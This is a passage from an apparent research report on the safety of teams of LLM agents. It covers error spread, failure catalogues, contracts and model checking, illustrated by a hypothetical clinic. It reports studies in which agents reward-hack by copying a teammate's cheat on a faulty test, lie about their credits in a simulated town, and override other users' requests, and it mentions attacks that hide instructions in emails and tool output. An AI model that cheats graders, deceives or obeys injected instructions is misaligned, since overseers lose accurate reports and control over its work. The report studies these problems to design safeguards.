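Here δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round, and β is the chance that the error passes along any one link. The matrix A records who reads whose messages, and I is the identity matrix. The error spreads at first if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A. If every agent in a team of n reads every other agent's messages, ρ(A) is n − 1.

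If β is 0.05 and δ is 0.2, then βρ(A) is 0.1 in a team of three, so the error shrinks by 10 per cent a round. In a team of ten, βρ(A) is 0.45, so the error grows by 25 per cent a round and almost doubles in three rounds. The agents are equally susceptible to errors in both teams, so testing one agent, or even a team of three, would not have revealed this growth.

The infection model's curves closely followed the spread of errors in teams arranged as a star, a chain and a mesh. But the researchers fitted β and δ to those same teams, so this close fit does not show that the model can predict how errors will spread in a new team.

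### A catalogue of failures

The best-known attempt to classify such failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025). They read traces, the full records of a team's messages and actions, from seven software frameworks for building agent teams. They based their categories on the traces rather than choosing them in advance, and arrived at 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Kim and colleagues cite an agreement score of 0.88 for the labels (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The collection later grew to 1,642 traces, with a language model doing the labelling, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

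The table gives the shares that *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites from an analysis of more than 200 traces.

| Group | Share of failures | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.77% | Disobeying the task; disobeying the role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
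| Checking the result | 21.30% | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking wrongly |

The two decimal places suggest more precision than the figures have. *Maat* (2026) warns that the frequencies differ between revisions of the catalogue. They are also shares of the failures found, so an assessor cannot use them to determine how often a team fails or whether a single agent would have failed less.

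The catalogue also doesn't cover every kind of team. Cemri and colleagues drew it from systems whose agents share a workspace and a coordinating program. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their own private records, as agents from different hospitals would. Three of the 14 failures, including the loss of a shared conversation history, cannot occur among these agents. They also fail in ways the catalogue doesn't list, such as never discovering that another agent could have done the task.

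Failures in the last group may matter most for the outcome, even though the group is the smallest, because a good check can stop a mistake from any other source. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to its own agents' runs and found that wrong checking best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. With the model Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. With two other models it was also far more common in failed runs, but it still occurred in 43 and 50 per cent of the successful ones.

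### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents can also pick up one another's misconduct, such as reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, each with its design and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments cover 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

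Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer to pass the test. In most of the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check had marked any code that passed the tests as accepted.

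Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, and 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when Vaid removed it.

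Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, but Vaid repeated the key comparisons on other models. The next table gives the share of agents that cheated after seeing different numbers of accepted cheats.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
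| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the Opus 5.5 result does not show that Anthropic's models are immune in general.

Vaid considers whether agents copy an accepted cheat because they take it as permission or because it gives them working code when they have found no honest way to pass. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so permission matters, but the high remaining rate suggests that the code matters too. In another experiment, a second copy of the model reviewed each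 submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, 59 still cheated. This is awkward for a safety case, because the cheat spread through the record of rejected work even though the reviewer caught almost every instance.

The habit could carry over to a new task. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though its record was empty. Only 32 per cent did so when the first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39 against 32 per cent. The effect therefore seems to depend mainly on the text of the conversation, and clearing that text between tasks might remove much of the effect.

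Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. When the honest agents warned about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12 per cent. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a planted cheater does not always cause cheating to spread.

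Warnings in the team chat worked best before the cheat had official approval. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat with no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was labelled as accepted.

The causal evidence is strong, because Vaid changed one feature of the record at a time and kept the model and the rule the same. It is also narrow, because every task was a programming problem that no honest agent could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. A clinic would rarely give its prescriber an impossible task, though a target such as "issue a prescription within five minutes" could occasionally be nearly impossible to meet. Agents have also copied one another outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that used exploits from a shared message board to carry out an attack.

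### Models in mixed company

Vaid's agents worked with copies of the same model, but in an open group an agent will also meet models from other companies. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) simulated a small town where ten agents could move about, talk, trade, vote on laws and break them. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception. Four versions of the town each used a different model for all ten agents, and a fifth mixed the four models. Each simulation ran for 15 days.

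In the town where every agent ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents committed no crimes and all ten survived. In the town where every agent ran Grok 4.1 Fast, the agents attacked one another and burned buildings, and all of them were dead within four days. In the mixed town, three of the ten agents survived.

Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on the agents around it, and that a model certified as safe in isolation may behave unsafely alongside other models. Their evidence for the second claim is thin. The two Claude agents in the mixed-model town committed three crimes in 8,168 actions (0.04 per cent), and one agent committed all three. The comparison town was full of Claude agents, so neither result measures how the model behaves in isolation.

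The larger changes were reductions in violations. Grok's violation rate fell from 4.6 per cent of actions in the Grok-only town to 0.4 per cent in the mixed town, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 5.3 to 4.2 per cent. Even Grok's fall is hard to interpret, because the Grok-only town lasted just four days and may have been in crisis for much of that time. The rates come from one representative run of each town. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times with broadly similar outcomes, but they make no causal claim about the models.

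In the same simulation, the Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, agents told others that they had run out of credits and needed help, when the town's accounts showed that they still had some. An assessor who counted only thefts, assaults and fires would have called this the safest town and missed the lying.

### Team structure

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams organised in different ways, giving each the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. In an independent team, the agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, one agent divided the work among the others and reviewed their results. In a decentralised team, all the agents debated until they reached a consensus.

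Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not of the increase in wrong answers. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did.

The rate of failed tasks is closer to what a safety case needs. The table below converts the average success rates on four of the six sets of tasks into error rates.

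| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 65% | 45% | 37% | 39% |
| Searching the web | 68% | 79% | 68% | 65% |
| Office work | 37% | 44% | 38% | 34% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 43% | 83% | 72% | 67% |

On financial analysis, where agents could search regulatory filings, news and other sources at the same time, every kind of team did much better than a single agent. A centralised team raised the success rate by 81 per cent. On Minecraft planning, every kind of team did much worse. A single agent looked up the recipe for an object, moved the materials and finished in three steps. A centralised team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, and used up its budget on messages about work that only the crafting agent needed to do. On software repairs, all the teams did slightly worse than a single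 agent.

Kim and colleagues stress the value of a central reviewer. The table supports this when centralised teams are compared with independent ones, but decentralised teams made slightly fewer errors than centralised ones on three of the four tasks. *From Spark to Fire* also found that errors spread quickly through a central agent and more slowly in decentralised teams. These findings are compatible because a central agent sees everyone's work and everyone acts on its instructions. It can stop an error before the others see it if it checks carefully, but otherwise it passes the error to the whole team.

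Kim and colleagues used their results to build a statistical model, which picked the best structure for 87 per cent of the configurations they had held back but explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance. A hospital could use the model to help choose a structure, but not to predict how often its team would fail.

### Where teams do better

Kim and colleagues used models from 2025 and a fixed budget. Since then, larger teams have done work that would take a single agent far longer, especially work that divides easily. In one Anthropic experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source programs for security flaws, discussed their findings in a forum and reviewed one another's reports. A separate agent decided which flaws were new and real. The team found 266, while agents working without coordination found 21.

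According to the account, this is not a twelvefold improvement, because the team used about four times as much output and searched more of the code. Where both groups searched the same code, the cost per flaw was about the same. But the two groups had only 12 flaws in common, so the team found many that the other agents had missed. A wrong report did little harm here, because the separate agent could reject it and no other agent's work depended on it.

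In a proof, later steps depend on earlier ones. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led the other 999, and they used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. No researcher directed them. A smaller team, guided by a researcher, had produced the first such proof in September 2026 in 11 days. The larger team generated a third as much output and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

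The comparison was not controlled, because the new team had a stronger model and started with 47 results that the earlier team had proved. Still, it shows that a mistake by one of 1,000 agents need not spoil the result. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so they could rely on each other's proofs without trusting each other. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, the automatic check was faulty, and its approval helped the cheat spread.

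Cemri and colleagues argued that removing the failures in their catalogue would take good organisation as well as better models. The proof offers some evidence that both matter. Anthropic's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, and a purpose-built platform solved that problem. The later team managed with general-purpose tools, which suggests that stronger models need less help, but it still had a leader, a shared database and a reliable check.

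Lean can check the agents' proofs but not their conduct, so Anthropic added other safeguards. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. A classifier examined every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. Martin calls the run a toy experiment and says that no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents. The time, output and length of the proof measure productivity, so an assessor cannot use them to estimate how much misconduct each safeguard would catch.

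Agents that represent different people have a harder task. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), simulated users shared things such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four environments, users did worse when each had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them. A hospital whose departments each brought their own agent might have similar problems, even if every department were happy with its agent.

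### What the experiments can support

Developers can no longer argue that agents will behave well in a team because they behave well alone, since Vaid's experiments provide a counterexample. To show that a team will behave well, a developer needs evidence from a system much like the one in the safety case, because results can vary with the instructions, the model and the task. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence in the instructions made cheating several times as common, switching to a different model stopped it, and giving the agents a different problem kept it from spreading through a network. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, centralised teams cut the error rate by about two-fifths on financial analysis but raised it by about two-thirds on Minecraft planning.

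The results are therefore evidence about particular models, instructions, structures and tasks. To claim that its prescriber notices false histories, the hospital would need to plant some and count how many the prescriber caught, using the same model versions, prompts and hand-overs as in the clinic. Even a perfect score might not be enough. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in none of 84 trials, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 3.5 per cent, which would be far too high a rate of dangerous prescriptions.

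Safeguards outside the agents are easier to carry over to a new model. Akkil and colleagues recommend having a separate program check certain conditions before an agent's action can take effect, whatever the agent has concluded. In the clinic, such a program could block every drug order until the patient had confirmed the written allergy list. The hospital could test this program once and keep using it after replacing the prescriber's model. The patient might still confirm a list with a mistake, but the interviewer's summary would no longer reach the prescriber unchecked.

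## Why safe agents can form an unsafe group, and what contracts add

A program that only blocks unconfirmed drug orders is small enough to test thoroughly. Engineers have long hoped to build whole groups from parts like this, which they can check one at a time.

### The case for smaller parts

Jennings and colleagues' first reason for building communities of agents was that an agent handling only part of a problem meets fewer kinds of input, so its program can be simpler and more reliable. People also find a large task easier to think about once they have divided it. A robotics laboratory at the University of the West of England took the idea further. Harper's *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (2000) reports that the laboratory's approach was to spread information processing as widely as possible among the agents and let intelligent behaviour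 emerge from their interaction, to keep each agent simple.

This is attractive for a safety case. An assessor can examine three small agents more closely than one large one, and evidence about two of them might still hold after the third is replaced. But the argument covers only the reliability of the parts, not whether they work together. Jennings and colleagues gave the example of building a house. Separate designers can each solve their own problem, such as room sizes, wiring or plumbing, and still produce plans that no later work can reconcile. The total cost may also exceed a budget of £70,000 that no single designer was responsible for.

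Harper preferred designs that avoid much of this problem because their parts barely communicate. One such robot collected empty drink cans in an ordinary office. Each module read the sensors itself, and a fixed priority order determined which one controlled the motors. No module could mislead another, because they exchanged no messages. The clinic cannot copy this design, since the prescriber needs the interviewer's history. Harper also considered such designs suitable only for research. If engineers at that time were asked to include AI in a safety-critical product, Harper advised them to remove it, isolate it behind conventional safeguards or, if they could do neither, withdraw from the project.

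### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Spera (2026) proved formally, in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, that checking each agent separately is not enough to show that a group is safe. In Spera's model, a capability is something a system can do, such as reading a record or sending a message. A rule S → T means that once all the capabilities in the set S are available, those in T become available too. The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is the set of all capabilities an agent can reach from A. One finds it by applying every rule whose conditions hold, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears (forward chaining, as in old expert systems). If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, A is safe when cl(A) contains no member of F.

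The smallest counterexample has three capabilities and one rule:

{u₁, u₂} → {f}, where f is forbidden.

An agent that has only u₁ cannot use the rule, so cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and the agent is safe. An agent that has only u₂ is safe for the same reason. But cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, so the pair can reach the forbidden result.

In the clinic, u₁ might be the interviewer's ability to read a patient's full record, and u₂ the prescriber's ability to send messages to outside pharmacies. The forbidden result f is disclosing a full record to an outsider. Neither agent can do this alone, but the interviewer can copy the record into a message to the prescriber, who can forward it outside.

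The failure depends on the rule needing both capabilities. If every rule needed only one, cl(A ∪ B) would equal cl(A) ∪ cl(B), and two safe agents would always make a safe pair. Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two public collections in which programs combined several tools, and found that 42.6 per cent contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This figure does not measure how often such steps are dangerous.

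Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Security engineers have studied for decades how an attacker can combine harmless permissions into a harmful one. The theorem shows that an assessor cannot infer the safety of a group from the safety of each agent alone. It does not show that most groups of safe agents are unsafe, or that a check on the whole group must fail. In Spera's model, an assessor can perform such a check by pooling the agents' capabilities, computing the closure and looking for anything forbidden. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the rule list.

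Spera also proposes listing in advance every minimal unsafe set, which is a combination of capabilities that reaches a forbidden result when no smaller part of it does. A hospital could then reject any team whose pooled capabilities include one of these sets. The list may be very long. If a forbidden result has ten preconditions, each with its own two capabilities, either of which can supply it, there are at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal unsafe sets. Checking whether a given set is minimal and unsafe appears to be tractable, although Spera states that it is intractable in the worst case. The check requires one closure for the whole set and one more for each member left out.

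A bigger difficulty is that the check finds only dangers that someone has written into the rules, and nobody has a complete list of what several language-model agents can do together. The model also does not represent order. An agent never loses a capability, and the closure is the same whichever rule is applied first, so the check could not detect that the prescriber read the history too early.

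Spera's conclusion that better component design cannot repair the failure is true if designers ask only that each agent be harmless on its own. But designers who also consider what the prescriber might receive from the interviewer can restrict the prescriber's outgoing messages to a drug, a dose and a patient number. This changes only one component, and it stops the interviewer from sending a record out through the prescriber.

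### Assumptions and guarantees

A contract records this kind of reasoning for one agent. It consists of an assumption A about the agent's surroundings, including the other agents, and a guarantee G that the agent must keep whenever A holds. The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ means that agent M satisfies the contract. An agent breaks its contract only if A is true and G is false, so any behaviour satisfies the contract when A is false.

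*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) describes the simplest rule for combining two components, M₁ and M₂:

If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

Here P is the property that the pair should have, "true" means no assumption, and ‖ means that the components run together. An engineer checks the first condition using M₁ and the statement A, and the second using only M₂ and A. This avoids searching the joint states of the components, whose number rises steeply as a group grows.

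*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that for communicating programs this rule is sound, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises, and complete, meaning that a suitable A exists whenever the pair has property P. But the completeness proof uses M₂ itself as the assumption, which saves no work, because a useful assumption must be much simpler than the component it describes. *Handling state space explosion in verification of component-based systems* (2017) treats finding such an assumption as the key to the method, and reports that having to write assumptions by hand strongly limited the method's use.

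### Contracts for the clinic

Suppose the hospital wants to show that the clinic never orders a drug to which the patient has a known allergy. A first attempt at the contracts might look like this:

| Agent | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer | The patient answers truthfully | Records every symptom and drug allergy that the patient mentions |
| Diagnostician | The history describes the symptoms correctly | Sends the prescriber a diagnosis that fits the symptoms |
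| Prescriber | The diagnosis is correct | Never orders a drug that conflicts with the history |

All three contracts look reasonable, and the hospital could test each agent against its own, but together they do not guarantee the goal. The prescriber's guarantee prevents a dangerous order only if the history lists every known allergy when the prescriber reads it. The prescriber's contract omits this assumption, and no other agent guarantees it. The interviewer must record what the patient mentions, but the patient may mention an allergy too late, or never mention it because nobody asked. In either case, the clinic can order penicillin for an allergic patient even though all three agents meet their contracts.

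Once the hospital has written the missing assumption down, it can look for an agent to guarantee it:

| Agent | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer | The patient's answers and medical record together name every known drug allergy | Asks about allergies, reads the record, lists every allergy found in either, and only then marks the list complete |
| Diagnostician | The history describes the symptoms correctly | Sends a diagnosis that fits the symptoms, and never changes the allergy list |
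| Prescriber | A list marked complete contains every known drug allergy | Orders a drug only if the list is marked complete and the drug does not conflict with it |

The derivation now works. Suppose the prescriber orders penicillin. The prescriber's guarantee implies that the list was marked complete and contained no penicillin allergy. The interviewer's guarantee implies that the list contained every allergy in the patient's answers and record when the interviewer marked it complete. The diagnostician's guarantee implies that the diagnostician has not altered the list since. If the interviewer's assumption is also true, the patient had no known penicillin allergy when the interviewer finished the list.

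The only fact the derivation uses about the diagnostician is that it doesn't change the list. The hospital could therefore install a new diagnostician without repeating this part of the safety argument, provided the new one has no permission to edit the list. But no agent can guarantee that the information from patients and records includes every known allergy. The hospital has to support that assumption with evidence from outside the group, such as an audit of its records, or exclude patients for whom it is doubtful.

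A prescriber that never ordered anything would also satisfy these contracts. The hospital needs a further guarantee that patients eventually receive treatment, and such guarantees are harder to combine.

### Promises that depend on each other

The argument about penicillin runs in one direction, from the patient to the prescriber, but promises between agents can also be circular. Suppose the interviewer promises to finish the history once the diagnostician has said which questions matter, and the diagnostician promises to say which questions matter once the history is finished. Both agents can keep their promises while the patient waits forever, because "X if Y" and "Y if X" are both true when neither X nor Y happens. An engineer therefore can't use these two promises alone to prove that either task will get done.

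*Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) traces the danger to circular promises that something will eventually happen. Promises that something bad will never happen are easier to handle, because the engineer can reason one step at a time. Suppose the interviewer and the prescriber can both edit a list of the patient's current drugs, and each promises that if the list has been correct so far, its own next edit will leave it correct. If the list is correct at the start, it then stays correct after every edit. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) credits Misra and Chandy with using induction over time for this purpose in 1981. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) points out that the starting point needs its own check. The order of edits also needs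 a check, because two agents that edit the same version at the same moment can each make a correct change and still produce a wrong list.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) applies circular promises to agents that learn by trial and error. In its smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only (1, 1) is unsafe. Without promises, each agent must always choose 0 in case the other chooses 1, even if the team would do best with (1, 0). If the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first can safely choose 1.

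Their method tests a whole set of promises at once:

1. Check that the promises together imply the safety requirement for the team.
2. List every joint situation, including how far each agent has progressed with its promise.
3. Discard any situation in which an agent has broken its promise, or in which no set of permitted actions would keep the team within the remaining situations.
4. Repeat the third step until it removes nothing more.

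The researchers proved that if the starting situation is not eliminated, the team stays safe as long as each agent follows its own list of permitted actions, without needing to consult the others. They tried the method on six simulated tasks. In one, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through. The runner can enter because the others have promised to stay until it reaches the goal. For three of the tasks, including this one, no set of permissions could enforce the full safety requirement regardless of what the other agents did.

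The proof requires an accurate finite-state model of the environment. Step 2 also brings back the joint states that contracts were meant to avoid, so the method makes circular promises trustworthy but loses much of the reduction in states.

### Contracts over tool calls

Nobody has an accurate finite model of a language-model agent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey published in August 2026, found no general method for deriving the safety of an arbitrary group from proofs about its members. It lists contracts for language-model agents, whose outputs can vary from run to run, as an open problem.

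*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) avoids part of the problem by ignoring the agent's reasoning and checking its tool calls, the requests through which it acts on other software. One contract in the paper requires an approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If an agent obtains approval and then tries to refund $50, the checker blocks the request. The checker turns each contract into a small state machine that processes the calls in order, so it can enforce rules about sequences and running totals, which checking each call separately could not do.

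The researchers tested the checker on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The written procedures permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures included in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judging every call | 24% | 98% |
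| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the agent given written instructions avoided only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98 per cent, so the contracts' protection carried over to a new model.

The contracts stop only violations of the rules they contain. In 5,435 recorded runs where agents had broken the procedures, the contracts caught about 75 per cent of the violations. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rest to rules that the contracts did not cover. When they replayed attacks that hid instructions in emails and other data, the contracts cut the attacks' success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent. Most of the attacks that still worked involved no harmful tool call. Some, for example, only changed what the agent told the user.

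Xiao and colleagues check each contract separately, treat other agents as part of the environment, and leave combining contracts across agents to future work. Their checker could stop the prescriber from ordering a drug before the interviewer has marked the allergy list complete, but someone would still have to show from the separate contracts that the clinic as a whole is safe.

### Contracts for teams that learn

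*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) combines contracts across agents. Its main example is a maze in which a king, a knight and a rook move as in chess. The pieces open gates by standing on coloured plates, and the king has to reach a throne. Each step of the plan has a contract with a time limit and a minimum probability of success. Klukas and Neary proved that if two agents satisfy the contracts for different steps, the pair satisfies the combined contract, provided that the assignment is possible (one piece cannot press two plates at once, for instance). The proof is short because each requirement concerns a single step.

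The contracts also helped the training program divide the work among the pieces. At first it assigned the king to press a yellow plate, and the king succeeded in only 1 per cent of attempts. The program then switched to another route and gave more of the work to the knight and the rook, after which the king completed the final step in 99 per cent of attempts. On three other tasks, every trained team succeeded in 100 per cent of the final tests, and competing methods needed roughly 7 to 11 times as much training time.

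These success rates do not prove that the agents satisfy their contracts, because a contract requires the minimum probability to hold from the worst possible starting position, and Klukas and Neary estimated success from sample runs. They also assume that only one step is in progress at a time and that idle agents never get in the way. The second assumption holds in the maze because several pieces can share a square. Altmann and colleagues saw two moving robots block each other at a doorway, which could not happen under these assumptions. The composition rule is valid, but it applies to teams whose designers have already removed much of the interaction.

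### Joining communication protocols

A group can also fail because of how its agents communicate. A protocol is a set of rules for the format and order of messages. Agents commonly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to reach tools and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) to delegate tasks to one another. A program called a bridge can pass messages between the two protocols.

Suppose one protocol requires the patient's consent before an agent shares a record, and another has no consent step. If a bridge connects the two, a request that crosses to the second protocol can reach the record without consent, even though every program follows its own protocol correctly. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, modelled five ways of joining agent protocols and specified 21 security properties that should hold after the join. Using a model checker, a program that searches every reachable state of a model,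 they found violations of 20 properties. They report that analysing each protocol separately could not have revealed any of these violations.

This matches Spera's theorem only loosely, because the separate protocols were not safe to begin with. Zheng and Zhang checked five of them against 11 security principles and found 33 violations. Some of the failures after joining start from such a weakness. For example, a tool returns text with hidden instructions, nobody filters it, and an agent on the other side of the bridge gains powers it should not have. The study therefore gives good evidence that a weakness in one protocol can cause harm in another, but less evidence about how often two safe protocols make an unsafe pair.

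The models were also small, with two or three agents and two capabilities. A violation in a small model is a real flaw in that model, but the one property that held might fail in a larger group. Zheng and Zhang have withheld the full results while they notify the affected developers.

They also found that no protocol specifies what a bridge must do. A contract could fill this gap, for instance by making the bridge refuse any request that lacks a consent required by either protocol. The hospital would then have to treat the bridge as a fourth member of the group, with its own tests and place in the safety argument.

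### Contracts for messages in prose

A program can check a contract only if it can tell whether the contract's conditions are met. For example, it can check that a refund is at most $42, or that the interviewer marked the list complete before the prescriber read it. A contract can therefore control who sends a message, when, to whom and in what format, even if the message is in ordinary English. It is much harder to check whether "no serious drug reactions" is a fair summary of what the patient said.

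The hospital could avoid some of this difficulty by replacing prose with fixed fields wherever safety depends on the content. For example, each allergy entry could contain a drug, a reaction and a quotation from the patient. A program could confirm that the quotation appears in the transcript, which would catch invented allergies but not omitted ones. To catch omissions, the program could search the transcript for the name of every drug the clinic uses and, for each one it finds, require the interviewer to state whether the patient had reacted to it. This would have caught the childhood rash after amoxicillin, but not if the patient had called the drug "the pink medicine I had when I was small".

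A second language model might recognise the pink medicine, but it would sometimes be wrong. Xiao and colleagues compared both kinds of check on 571 records of agents' behaviour, about half of them unsafe. Their contracts scored 91.8 per cent on a measure that combines missed dangers with false alarms, while the language model GPT-4o scored 74.4 per cent. The cases the contracts missed depended on meaning, and a more elaborate system built around a language model did better than the contracts. Any guarantee that relies on a language model's judgement holds only with some probability, which the hospital would have to measure.

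Neither kind of check can establish that the contract's requirements are the right ones. Harper made this point about formal methods in general. Engineers can use them to show that a design matches its specification, but they have to take the specification as given. For example, a clinician has to decide whether a childhood rash counts as an allergy before any program can check that the interviewer has listed every allergy.

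## What formal verification can prove about a group

Once the hospital has decided what its agents must do, engineers can try to prove that the agents do it. The main automatic method is model checking, in which a program examines every state that a model of the system can reach. If the program finds no violation, the requirements hold for every order of events in the model, including orders that testers might not think to try.

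### Checking a referral protocol

The hypothetical clinic is partly based on the referral protocol from the University of Edinburgh lecture, and that protocol is small enough to check by hand. The diagnostician requests an interview, the interviewer sends back the clinical information, and the diagnostician then offers the patient a diagnosis. An engineer wants to prove that every request leads to a diagnosis.

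The engineer starts by modelling each agent as a machine with a few states. The actions in brackets move the agent from one state to the next.

| Agent | States and actions |
|---|---|
| Patient | not waiting → (request) → waiting → (diagnosis) → not waiting |
| Diagnostician | ready → (request) → preparing → (interview) → expecting information → (information) → deciding → (diagnosis) → ready |
| Interviewer | free → (interview) → interviewing → (information) → free |

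The model checker combines the three machines into one, called their product. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 2000) defines it precisely. The product's states are the joint states of the agents. When several agents share an action, they all take it together, and the other agents stay in their current states. The product has 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 joint states, but only four are reachable because the shared actions force the agents to move together. These four form a single loop: request, interview, information, diagnosis, and back to the start.

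Next, the engineer writes the property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. G means "at every moment from now on", F means "now or at some later moment", and ¬ means "not". In this model only a diagnosis ends the patient's wait, so the property is

G(waiting → F ¬waiting).

The checker searches for a run that breaks the property, meaning one where the patient waits forever. An endless run through finitely many states must return to a state it has already visited, so the checker only has to look for a reachable loop in which the patient is always waiting. The only loop in this product passes through "not waiting", so the property holds.

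But the table omits the possibility that the diagnostician fails to reach a diagnosis. In the lecture's protocol, the diagnostician sends a diagnosis only if its decision procedure produces one. If the procedure can fail and leave the diagnostician in the state "deciding", the product gains one transition, from "waiting, deciding, free" back to itself. The checker then reports a counterexample in which the request, interview and information are followed by a failed decision repeated forever.

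The engineer can assume that the decision always succeeds, which removes the extra transition and restores the proof. According to the Edinburgh lecture, one can prove the property only with such assumptions, and the safety case then has to support them with other evidence. Alternatively, the engineer could change the protocol so that the diagnostician refers the patient to a doctor whenever it cannot decide. The engineer could then prove that every request leads to a diagnosis or a referral, on the weaker assumption that the diagnostician detects its own failures.

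The proof also needs an assumption about the interviewer. The lecture does not model the conversation between patient and interviewer, and a patient who walked out halfway would block the diagnosis just as a failed decision does. The formula sets no deadline, so a diagnosis after ten years would satisfy it. The lecture uses simulation to find out whether patients get a diagnosis "in reasonable time".

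Proving a prohibition takes fewer assumptions. To prove that the prescriber never reads the history before the interviewer has marked the allergy list complete, the engineer does not have to assume that any task ever finishes. If the design allowed a premature reading, the checker would return the exact steps that lead to it, even if those steps had not occurred in a thousand tests.

### The cost of checking a group

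Checking a single finite model is fast. Kupferman and colleagues give methods whose running time grows in proportion to the model's size. For CTL, a widely used temporal logic, it also grows in proportion to the formula's length. For richer logics that include formulas like the one above, it can grow exponentially with that length, but engineers can usually keep formulas short.

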